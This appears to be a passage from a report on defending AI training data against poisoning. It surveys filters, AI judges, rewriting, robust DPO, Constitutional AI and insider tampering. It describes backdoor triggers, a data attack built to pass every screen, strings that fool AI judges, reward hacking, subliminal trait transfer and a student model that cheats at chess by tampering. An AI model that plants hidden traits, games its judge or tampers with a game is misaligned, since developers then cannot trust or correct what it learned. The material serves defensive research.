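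The best test on safety data is in *Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025). It used safety ratings of 350 items by 123 people, 19 of whom the dataset's makers had identified as spammers by other means. The study ranked everyone with three standard methods and removed the lowest scorers. Accuracy was best when only 2–4% of the people were removed, or about five at most. Most spammers looked like honest raters, and the few who stood out gave nearly the same answer every time. Stricter filtering often removed honest people with minority opinions. On a second dataset, with 40 spammers among 207 people, no method did better than removing nobody.

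### Odd words, outliers and AI judges

A word-frequency filter compares how often each word occurs in the delivery with how often it occurs in a reference dataset. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tested one on an older attack that inserts the word "BadMagick". The filter caught every poisoned example without a false alarm, but on a clean dataset it flagged 3.6% of examples, which would be about 360 in the batch of 10,000.

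Such a filter is much weaker against triggers made only of common words, such as the sentence Sanderson and colleagues used. A search for repeated sentences would find that trigger, but it would not find a trigger that consists of an emotional tone.

Outlier searches turn each example into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and look for examples far from the rest. One common measure is the Mahalanobis distance,

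d(x) = √( (x − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − μ) ),

where x is the example's embedding, μ the average embedding and S the matrix of variances and covariances. It counts a difference as larger when the data rarely varies in that direction. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025) tested this on poisoned preference pairs for image generators. With a threshold that flagged 5% of clean pairs, it caught 23.8% of the poison. At those rates, the buyer in the example would catch 12 poisoned pairs and wrongly flag about 500. Another outlier method, Isolation Forest, caught only 2.6%, fewer than flagging pairs at random.

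AI judges can detect suspicious meanings as well as odd words. In one test, Draganov and colleagues had GPT-5.1-mini read 1,000 examples, list any worrying themes and remove the examples that matched. It caught all of the "BadMagick" examples but also flagged 6% of the others. Judges do better when given details of the attack, though a buyer rarely has that much information. With a description of the attack, one judge caught every example in a set of innocent-looking answers about Israeli dishes, where the word-frequency filter caught none. Another, given the code that an attacker had used to hide information in multiple-choice answers, separated 1,035 coded answers from 1,035 ordinary ones without a mistake.

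### Activations and influence

A model's activations are the numbers it computes internally as it processes a text. Examples that share a trigger may produce similar activations even if their subjects differ. Activation clustering sorts examples into groups by their activations and treats a small, separate group as suspect. A related method, spectral signatures, gives each example the score

((hᵢ − h̄) · u)²,

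where hᵢ is the example's activations, h̄ is their average and u is the direction in which they vary most. It removes the highest scorers. With only 50 poisoned examples among 10,000, the greatest variation may well come from an ordinary difference, such as code versus conversation.

*SAFER* (2025) uses a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a reward model's activations into features that people can more easily interpret, to find the preference pairs that matter most for safety. The same features would help an attacker choose which pairs to reverse.

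Influence methods work backwards from a behaviour to the examples that caused it. In the simplest version, one training step of size η on example z changes the loss on a test answer t by about

−η · ∇L(t) · ∇L(z).

If the two gradients point the same way, training on z makes the test answer more likely. Fuller versions also account for the curvature of the loss. To use any of them, the buyer needs a model and an instance of the bad behaviour. With a backdoor, producing that instance usually requires knowing the trigger. Influence methods are therefore better suited to tracing the source of a fault the developer has already noticed than to inspecting a new delivery.

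| Method | Knowledge of the trigger | Trusted clean data |
|---|---|---|
| Known-answer questions | Needed if the attack uses a trigger | Dozens of pairs with certain answers |
| Worker statistics | Not needed | None, but several labels per item |
| Word frequencies | Not needed | A reference dataset |
| Outlier search | Not needed | Usually some, to set the threshold |
| AI judge | Not needed, though a description of the attack helps greatly | None |
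| Activation clustering | Not needed | None |
| Influence methods | Needed, or another instance of the behaviour | None |

### Data made to pass inspection

Draganov and colleagues designed their own attack, Phantom Transfer, so that these methods would have nothing to detect. In one case, they told a teacher model to love the United Kingdom and had it write short answers to the 52,000 ordinary prompts in the Alpaca dataset. They deleted every answer that matched any of about 100 patterns, such as "British" or "Parliament". GPT-5.1-mini then read each remaining answer three times, and they discarded those in which it detected even slight affection for the UK. One of the answers left in the dataset defines an API as "A software intermediary."

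They then trained other models on the remaining data and asked each one 50 questions about its favourite things. Models trained on clean data almost never named the chosen subject. The table shows the percentage of answers in which GPT-4.1 Mini named it after different treatments of the poisoned data. Removing a random tenth of the examples is the comparison.

| Treatment of the data | Catholicism | Reagan | Stalin | UK |
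|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random tenth removed | 66 | 78 | 59 | 36 |
| AI judge with a full description of the attack | 46 | 68 | 55 | 32 |
| Every answer reworded by another model | 32 | 24 | 22 | 52 |
| Activation clustering | 56 | 64 | 49 | 30 |
| Spectral signatures | 72 | 78 | 65 | 36 |
| Classifier trained on examples of the poison | 34 | 56 | 0 | 36 |

The word-frequency filters and AI judges flagged at most 5.8% of the poisoned examples, about the rate at which they flag clean ones. At that rate, the buyer in the earlier example would find no more than three of the 50. A version of the attack with a trigger, in which mentions of Ronald Reagan made the model favour Catholicism, also survived the informed judge and the rewording.

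Three details make the result less discouraging for a buyer. Rewording cut the rate by half or more for three of the four subjects, although Draganov and colleagues call its effect marginal. The informed judge was the same model the attackers had used to screen their data, which partly explains its failure, and a stronger judge might find more. The clustering test used embeddings from a general text model, whereas clustering methods normally use activations from the model being trained.

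The attack also requires poisoning a large share of the dataset. In the main experiments, every example was poisoned. Success depended on the proportion of poisoned examples rather than their number, the opposite of what Souly and colleagues found for simple backdoors. An annotator who supplies 50 examples in 10,000 could not expect the attack to work. A vendor that sold the whole dataset, or an intruder who could replace it, might be able to use it. Draganov and colleagues didn't test whether human reviewers would notice the poisoning.

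An attacker who knows the defence can defeat narrower filters too. *TraceGuard* (September 2026) describes a filter for training data that pairs images with text, and tests it against three attacks adapted to evade it. The filter still stopped two of them, but the share of poison it caught from the third fell from 100% to 12.67%. Adapting the third attack did not weaken it, since without any filter the adapted version succeeded 34% of the time, compared with 26% for the original.

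### Rewriting every example

A buyer can also rewrite all of the data without deciding which examples are bad. *Be Kind, Rewrite* (Halloran and Bhatt, May 2026) proposes a method called open-book benign rewriting. For each training example, a program finds the three most similar texts in UltraFeedback, a public dataset which the paper treats as safe. A language model with 8 billion parameters then rewrites the example, using these texts as reference and following instructions to remove any malicious intent. The buyer fine-tunes on the rewritten set.

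The argument for showing the safe texts is an application of Bayes' theorem. If the rewriter is in either a benign or a malicious "mode", then

odds of benign with the texts = odds of benign without them × P(texts | benign) / P(texts | malicious).

Suppose the odds of a benign rewrite start at 1.5 to 1, and the safe texts are three times as likely in the benign mode. The odds then become 4.5 to 1, which raises the probability from 60% to 82%. The proof assumes that this likelihood ratio is above 1, so it shows that safe texts help but not how much, and the experiments are better evidence.

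Halloran and Bhatt fine-tuned four Llama and Qwen models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on five backdoor attacks. The triggers included "BadMagic", "Discussing OpenAI" and "Current year: 2024". Each dataset had 400 poisoned and 400 ordinary examples. An attack succeeded if the model did not refuse a harmful request containing the trigger. The times cover rewriting, training and testing for one attack on the largest model.

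| Defence | Average attack success | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.6% | 4.7 minutes |
| Rewriting with safe texts | 30.7% | 6.5 minutes |
| Rewriting without them | 40.2% | 5.3 minutes |
| Plain paraphrasing | 41.0% | 6.4 minutes |
| CROW, which changes the training algorithm | 68.6% | 9.2 minutes |
| CleanGen, which filters words as the model writes | 49.0% | 33.7 minutes |

Rewriting 10,000 examples of this kind takes roughly 14 minutes on a single graphics processor. However, it left much of the backdoor in place, especially in Llama 3.1 8B, where attacks still succeeded 44.6% of the time. Rewriting also reduced the damage from poison with no trigger. When 2% of 5,000 examples were harmful, the same model's score on a test of harmful compliance rose from 2.1% to 72.0% without rewriting and to 33.4% with it.

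To measure how much rewriting reduces quality, Halloran and Bhatt rewrote LIMA, a small public set of demonstrations, and tested the resulting models on seven general benchmarks. Average scores were the same as with the original data or up to 2.4% higher. This is reassuring for general ability, but it is little evidence of how rewriting would affect the data that vendors charge most for. A buyer that paid a tax lawyer for a precise answer would hesitate to let a small model rewrite it in at most 256 tokens, under instructions to be terse.

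Half of each backdoor dataset was poisoned, far more than an annotator could poison, so the success rates may not carry over to a delivery that is mostly clean. Halloran and Bhatt did not test an attacker who knew about the rewriting. Such an attacker could choose a trigger that rewriting preserves, such as a subject or a tone. Most of the opinions that Graf and colleagues planted in web text also survived rewriting.

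### Training that tolerates flipped labels

For preference data, a developer can limit the damage that any set of false labels could do. In simplified DPO models, flipping a pair's label shifts the gradient by a fixed vector, βv, where v is the difference between the two replies' features. In October 2026, Yang and colleagues used this property to build a version of DPO that tolerates a stated number, K, of flipped labels.

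Their method gives each pair the score s = β|v|. Flipping the label reverses the arrow but doesn't change its length, so an attacker cannot alter the score that way. The simplest version, Trim-K, deletes the K pairs with the highest scores before training. For any K or fewer flips among N pairs, the gradient then differs from the clean one by at most

(error from deleting honest pairs) + K · δ / (N − K),

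where δ is the highest score among the pairs that remain. A softer version keeps the top K pairs and gives them less weight. Either version can add a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

Trim-K deletes the K pairs whose replies differ most, without trying to identify false labels. In the batch of 10,000, with K set to 50, it would probably delete none of the poisoned pairs if the attacker had chosen them at random.

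Yang and colleagues tested the method on 160,000 pairs from Stanford Human Preferences and flipped 30% of the labels. The table shows how much each trained model differed from one trained on clean labels, measured by KL divergence, a statistical distance that is zero when there is no difference.

| Training method | No attack | Random flips | Flips of the highest-scoring pairs | Targeted flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
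| Ordinary DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| DPO with penalty | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Trim-K with penalty | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| rDPO, built for random errors | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| WDPO, built for changes in the data | 0.096 | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |

Trim-K works very well when the attacker flips exactly the pairs that Trim-K deletes. The targeted attack that Yang and colleagues developed in May flips pairs that pull the model towards a particular goal. Only 42% of those pairs were among the highest-scoring. Against this attack, Trim-K alone did worse than ordinary DPO. Most of the improvement came from the penalty, and an older method, WDPO, did slightly better still.

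The rDPO results show how much depends on the kind of error a method expects. For an assumed flip rate ε, it replaces each pair's loss ℓ(m), where m is the DPO margin, with

[ (1 − ε) · ℓ(m) − ε · ℓ(−m) ] / (1 − 2ε).

This cancels the effect of random flips on average. rDPO was easily the best method against random flips but the worst against targeted flips, which are not random.

At low poisoning rates, however, the protection does more harm than good. In smaller tests on three datasets, both versions with the penalty ended up further from the clean model than ordinary DPO did when the attacker flipped 5% of the labels, though they did better than ordinary DPO at 20% and 30%. Yang and colleagues did not test 0.5%, but a buyer who expects so few flips would probably do better with ordinary DPO.

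The buyer must also guess K, the number of flips to guard against. When K was 48,000 but nobody had attacked the data, Trim-K moved the model 0.018 from the clean one, and the softer version moved it 0.007. Yang and colleagues could choose K by comparing results with a clean model, which a real buyer wouldn't have. Even so, fewer than half of their choices were at least as large as the true number of flips, so the guarantee often would not have applied.

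The models in these tests were also far simpler than a chatbot. The main one had 384 adjustable weights and ranked existing replies using features from a frozen text model. A small nonlinear version gave similar results, but the guarantee doesn't cover it because it requires vectors that stay fixed during training, and in the nonlinear version they change. None of the attacks used a trigger. A backdoor could leave the average distance almost unchanged and still work whenever its trigger appeared.

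### Why safety data is hardest to screen

A dataset that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests has to contain harmful requests. In the data used by Sanderson and colleagues, both the clean and the poisoned demonstrations start from requests such as one for a terrorist attack plan, so a content filter that flagged such requests would flag nearly all of the harmful-request data. In the "BadMagick" test, the judge's false alarms were likewise examples that contained bad behaviour but not the trigger.

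A judge can look for harmful answers in demonstrations instead of harmful requests. But a correctly labeled preference pair can also contain a harmful reply, as the rejected one. Flipping the pair leaves the request and both replies unchanged and only swaps which reply is marked as preferred.

Safety labels are also noisy. Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers agreed 63% of the time. At that rate, a second annotator who checked all 10,000 pairs would catch about 32 of the 50 reversed labels and raise about 3,700 false alarms. Some disagreements are worth keeping because they reflect real differences about what is harmful, and a buyer who deleted every disputed pair would lose them.

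Halloran and Bhatt's rewriter turns malicious requests into harmless ones, so a model trained on its output would be trained on fewer refusals. They suggest adding the method to safety training in future but have not tested it there. Trim-K might also delete the pairs that teach refusal best, since a clear refusal and a detailed harmful answer are about as different as two replies can be.

A narrower check would avoid some of these problems. A judge could ignore the request and flag only pairs in which the preferred reply gives more dangerous help than the rejected one, much like the rule Meta applied to its Llama 2 data. The buyer could then look for a word, subject or worker that the flagged pairs share. A saboteur could still evade this check by preferring the slightly worse of two acceptable answers, but would need many more labels to do much harm.

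## Constitutional AI and other replacements for outside annotators

Screening bought data is difficult, so a developer may prefer to buy less of it and have a language model produce the labels, or hire annotators as employees. Both options reduce the number of outsiders who handle the training data, but they give more influence to whoever controls the model or works inside the company.

### Critiques, revisions and machine-made labels

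Anthropic's Constitutional AI was the founding example of AI feedback. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) trained chatbots of up to 52 billion parameters to be harmless without asking anyone to label harmful answers. Instead, they wrote 16 short principles, called a constitution, and had a model apply them. They also wanted to fix Anthropic's earlier chatbots, which often refused to discuss sensitive topics because crowdworkers had rewarded evasive replies.

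The first stage produced demonstrations. A model trained only to be helpful answered requests designed to provoke harm, such as one for help getting into a neighbour's wifi. The researchers then showed it a principle drawn at random and asked it to criticise its own answer, for example because using someone else's wifi invades their privacy. Next, it rewrote the answer to remove the problem. The researchers repeated this until they had four revisions for each request, and fine-tuned a pretrained model on all of them. The critiques were often inaccurate or exaggerated, but the revisions were generally less harmful than the original answers.

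In the second stage, the fine-tuned model writes two replies to each harmful request. A feedback model reads the request, one random principle and the replies, marked A and B, and the researchers record how probable it finds each letter as the answer. The label is

p = P(A) / (P(A) + P(B)).

If the feedback model gives A a probability of 0.42 and B 0.18, then p is 0.7. The reward model trains on the loss

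L = −p · log q − (1 − p) · log(1 − q),

where q is its own predicted probability that A is better. A human annotator's click is the special case in which p is 1 or 0. The rest of the process is ordinary RLHF.

Crowdworkers found the resulting models less harmful than models trained on human harmlessness labels, at the same level of helpfulness. With too much training, though, the models became harsh or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most replies to harmful requests.

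### The human data that remained

Constitutional AI removed human labels only for harmlessness. The table counts the main kinds of data.

| Data | From people | From models |
|---|---|---|
| Requests meant to provoke harm | 42,496 | 140,335 |
| Harmlessness comparisons | 0 | 182,831 |
| Helpfulness comparisons | 135,296 | 0 |
| Extra prompts for reinforcement learning | 0 | 965,442 |

People still made 43% of the comparisons. Workers from Surge AI also tested the finished models, in about 18,400 further comparisons.

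An annotator attempting the ETH Zurich attack could still have written a harmful request with a trigger, but the feedback model would have judged which reply was better. The attacker would have had to put harmful requests into the helpfulness project instead, where people still made that judgement. Poisoning 5% of all the comparisons would have taken about 15,900 false labels, more than seven times as many as in the Zurich attack and 12% of the comparisons the helpfulness workers labelled.

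The trigger would also have had to appear often during reinforcement learning. People wrote about 178,000 of the 1.28 million prompts for that stage, so getting the trigger into 5% of all the prompts would have required adding it to 64,000, over a third of those written by people. These estimates assume that the Zurich rates apply here. They may be too high, because a model wrote the remaining prompts by imitating examples and could have copied a trigger that was common in them.

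### What developers disclose in 2026

Anthropic still uses outside annotators. The system card for Claude Opus 5, published with the model in July 2026, describes workers hired through "data work platforms" for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing. Anthropic also says it trained the model to follow the values in Claude's constitution, but the section on these workers doesn't give the proportions of human and AI labels.

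The European Union's AI Act also requires a public summary of a model's training data, and enforcement began on 2 August 2026. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) lists preference data, private third-party datasets, and synthetic data, some of it from the company's unreleased models. It also mentions data derived from employees' use of internal models, but gives no amounts for any of these. The form has fields for crawlers, licences, user data and synthetic data, but none for annotators.

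OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking lists users and "human trainers and researchers" among the sources of training data but doesn't give amounts. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers GPT-6 Astra and every later release in its lifecycle, although their training data may differ.

Google and Meta do little better on a scorecard from AIAL, a research lab in Dublin. AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency* grades Google's summary for Gemini 3 Pro C+ for transparency and C for usefulness. Meta's Muse Spark gets C and D+, the same as Claude Opus 5, while GPT-6 Astra gets C+ and D+. The lab found no summary for 46 models that seemed to need one, including Gemini 3.7 Flash. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) criticises Google for using one document for whole families of models, and describes companies' language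 about synthetic data as unclear. Meta published an exact count of its human comparisons for Llama 2 in 2023, so the industry has probably become less open about this since.

### Fewer simple labels, more expert work

In theory, the case for AI feedback is strong. Fewer outsiders handle the data, and a developer can run the same model on the same pair again and compare the labels, which would expose a label that somebody had edited. Colleagues can review sixteen principles on a single page, but nobody could read 182,831 human judgments and work out what they taught the model. When a rule changes, the developer can relabel everything without hiring anyone.

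Vendors' sales have grown fast, which suggests that AI feedback has not generally replaced outside workers. Mercor still gets nine-tenths of its revenue from makers of large models. Sales have probably grown because vendors now sell different work. According to 科技迷M, people in the industry had begun to worry that chatbots trained on ratings sounded clever but were still unreliable, which helps to explain the spending on rubrics. Vendors have advertised for chefs, archivists, private detectives and someone who can explain the humour of North American teenagers. 茄子 contrasts the mass labelling of earlier years with today's demand for legal reasoning, medical analysis and difficult code.

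There is less evidence that simple labelling has shrunk. Revenue can rise while the number of workers falls, since one hour from a lawyer at $400 an hour costs about as much as 27 hours of work at $15. Mercor forecasts that model makers will supply less than a third of its revenue by 2030, but because it expects to sell more to other companies. The forecast therefore doesn't show that model makers will buy less.

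AI feedback therefore seems to have removed some of the easiest access to training data, which crowdworkers had when they chose the better reply. It has done much less to limit the access of people who write demonstrations, rubrics and tasks.

### Text that fools the judge

With AI feedback, anyone who writes text that the judge reads can try to influence the label. The survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes JudgeDeceiver, an attack that uses optimisation to find text that manipulates a judge's verdict. Another attack puts emoji inside words, which splits them into unusual tokens and makes the judge worse at recognising harmful content. An annotator who writes prompts but no longer labels replies might regain some control through such attacks, although a buyer's filters should easily find emoji in the middle of words.

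A model in training can also discover a judge's weaknesses without an attacker. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) calls trivial answers that win approval "master keys" and introduces judges trained to resist them. *AdvJudge-Zero* (2025) finds more of these strings by sampling from the judge's own next-token predictions, so a model could plausibly write them during training. The strings also fooled a reward model with 70 billion parameters.

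Whether a model exploits a weakness depends on how often it stumbles on it. The researchers behind *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) estimate this from the number of rewarded cheats in each training step, which is roughly

N · f · a,

where N is the number of attempts per step, f the share of attempts that contain the string, and a the share of those that the judge accepts. With f at 4% and a at 10%, they expected about one rewarded cheat per step, which implies about 250 attempts. Over 300 steps that makes 300, about the number at which a model had exploited a judge they built with a deliberate flaw.

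The researchers planted the strings before these tests so that the model would produce them at a chosen rate. A vendor could do the same through the demonstrations it sells. It would need to know which phrases the customer's judge overrates, but none of its demonstrations would have to contain a false statement. Reinforcement learning with the faulty judge would then make the model produce those phrases more often.

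### One judge, every label

Human annotators make many mistakes, but different people tend to make different ones. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) repeats a common description of human feedback as "high-noise, low-bias" and of AI feedback as the reverse. If three annotators are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right about 90% of the time. Asking one model three times doesn't improve accuracy if it makes the same mistake each time.

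A judge that was consistently wrong about one subject would therefore do more damage than its overall accuracy suggests. If the judge in Constitutional AI had been consistently wrong about a subject that made up 1.2% of the AI-labelled comparisons, it would have produced over 2,100 wrong labels, as many as the attacker needed in Zurich. All of them would have been wrong in the same direction, and the subject could have worked like a trigger.

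An intruder could also poison the labels by editing the written rules. Each of the 16 principles governed about 11,400 labels, or 6% of the AI-generated total, so rewriting one sentence could in theory have changed thousands of them. This attack is much easier to prevent than annotator fraud, because a developer can restrict who edits the rules and compare them with an earlier copy.

A backdoor in the judge would be harder to find. If a developer trained its judge on poisoned preference data, the judge could reverse its choice whenever the trigger appeared, in every dataset it labelled afterwards. Checking its labels with a second judge would help only if the second had not been trained on the same data.

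### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A model that writes training data can also pass on its traits, even when the text has nothing to do with them. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect, called subliminal learning, in 2025. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe the usual procedure in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. Researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats, for example, and have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They delete any answer that contains anything else, then fine-tune a student model on the remaining answers. When asked to name its favourite animal, the student sometimes shares the teacher's preference.

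In the original experiments, the teacher and the student had to share a base model. A preference for owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Cloud and colleagues also gave a mathematical reason, which a simplified case can show. Suppose both models start with weights w₀, and the teacher has moved a small distance d from there to acquire its trait. Its output on a text x then changes by about J(x)d, where J(x) is the matrix of how strongly each output responds to each weight. If the student takes one training step of size η to bring its outputs closer to the teacher's, its weights move by

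s = η · J(x)ᵀ J(x) d.

The overlap between the two movements is

s · d = η · |J(x) d|²,

which can never be negative. Whatever the text is about, the student therefore doesn't move away from the teacher, and usually moves towards it. A student that starts from other weights has a different J, so the argument no longer applies. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) goes further and treats a shared starting point as a requirement.

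Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) showed in October, in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, that it isn't one. They trained student models on numbers generated by teacher models that favoured an animal, then counted the runs in which the student preferred that animal more than every comparison student did. The first three rows of the table cover versions of Pythia, a small open 160-million-parameter model. The last row pairs Pythia with OLMo, which has a different architecture.

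| Teacher and student | Runs above every comparison student | Median increase in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 points |

The original condition is therefore wrong as a strict rule but still useful as a guide, since the effect between different models was usually slight. The effect was more consistent when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, and the preference then passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. A developer that uses its own model as a teacher has all of these probabilities, but a customer that buys text doesn't normally receive them.

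Ordinary sentences can also transfer a preference from one model to an unrelated one better than numbers can. Draganov and colleagues trained Qwen3 14B on a dataset of short answers written by Gemma 3, a model from another company. The trained Qwen model named Ronald Reagan in 96% of its answers about favourites, though every example in the dataset was poisoned.

Traits other than simple preferences can also spread. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. A student with the same base model, whose training involved only number sequences, answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with women's names and on none with men's names. In another test, the teacher cheated at chess by tampering with the game. Its student tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the untrained model.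 Both students learned from the teacher's 32 most probable tokens at each position, so these results are more relevant to a developer's own synthetic data than to bought text.

Researchers disagree about how robust any of this is. Nief and colleagues found that the effect disappeared when they trained all of a model's weights instead of using LoRA, which trains only a small added set. It also weakened when the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation, differed between training and testing. Tang and colleagues saw transfer when they trained all the weights, but their model was more than 40 times smaller than the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that Nief and colleagues used. It is still unclear how robust the effect is in a large chatbot.

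The risk is greatest when a developer has one version of a model write training data for another version with the same base. If someone had poisoned the first version, the second might still learn the planted behaviour even if the developer filtered the text for it. Using a newly trained base for the second version should weaken the effect. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as neither a modification nor a fine-tune of an earlier model, so any traits in data written by its predecessors would have had to pass between different bases. Developers may also be able to check the trained model for such traits. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) presents a way to identify them from changes in the model's weights, without access to the training data.

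### Annotators on the payroll

Some developers still rely on human judgment but employ the annotators themselves. xAI hires many of its annotators directly and calls them AI tutors. In September 2025 Business Insider reported that xAI had laid off about 500 of its roughly 1,500 tutors. It dismissed mainly generalists and planned to expand its team of specialists tenfold. The company cut off the tutors' access to its systems the day it dismissed them, but kept paying them for a time.

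The specialists were harder to recruit. DoNews' *xAI暂停招聘AI导师，Grok专业训练策略调整* (2026), an automatically generated news brief, reports that in June 2026 xAI paused hiring accountants, scientists and comedians as tutors because its personnel department could not keep up with the applications. A few days later, Liang's *xAI recruits Chinese AI tutors in push into China* (2026) reported new recruitment for Chinese-language work. A vendor that interviews applicants automatically would have less trouble with a sudden rush.

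Employees can also produce training data while doing their normal jobs. In April 2026 Meta told its American staff that it would record their mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and screens to teach AI agents how people use computers. Token Runner's *Teaching AI to Do Your Job* (2026) quotes a Meta executive who told an employee that nobody could opt out on a company laptop. More than 1,800 people signed a petition against the plan. Accounts conflict on whether Meta trained a model on the recordings.

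Meta bought 49% of Scale AI for about $14 billion in June 2025, but the deal did not bring annotation in-house or, by itself, change who could submit false data. Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, moved to Meta, while Scale remained a separate company and its annotators remained contractors. The deal worried Scale's other customers for a different reason, because a rival now owned nearly half of the company that held their project files. Reuters reported that month that Google, then Scale's largest customer, had expected to spend about $200 million with it that year but now planned to leave. OpenAI was also winding down its work with Scale, though it had begun to do so before the deal. Meta kept buying from outside vendors too, including Mercor, which it worked with until the 2026 breach.

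The table compares the two ways of hiring. Practice varies, and some vendors vet people more carefully than some employers do.

| | Contractor through a vendor | Employee |
|---|---|---|
| Vetting | The vendor's checks, often automated | The employer's own checks, and colleagues who see the person regularly |
| Access | Usually one project at a time | Often internal messages, software and several datasets |
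| Cost | Hours worked, plus the vendor's share | A salary, even between projects |
| Expertise | Almost any profession, for a few hours | Fields with steady work |

Cost and expertise explain why even rich companies still buy from vendors. Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors, so a physicist who earns $170 an hour costs the customer roughly $255. If employing a physicist costs $200,000 a year, hiring one is cheaper only when the company needs more than about 784 hours of work a year. Few companies need that many hours from some other specialists, such as private detectives.

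A smaller workforce also reduces the chance of hiring a saboteur. If, as before, one person in a thousand is hostile, a project with 1,000 contractors has a 63% chance of including at least one, while a team of 50 employees has a 5% chance. But a hostile employee may have write access to a whole dataset, the principles or the judge.

AI companies have already reported tampering by insiders. In October 2024 ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, confirmed that it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with the training of an AI model. It denied reports of enormous losses and said that its commercial models were unaffected. In May 2025 xAI's chatbot, Grok, began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt by someone who had circumvented its review process, and did not name the person. That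 change did not touch the training data, but a similar edit to an AI judge's instructions would affect every label the judge produced until somebody noticed.

Employers can limit what one person could do. In-house annotators don't need more access than contractors have, and a company can require a second person to approve every change to the principles, the judge or a finished dataset.
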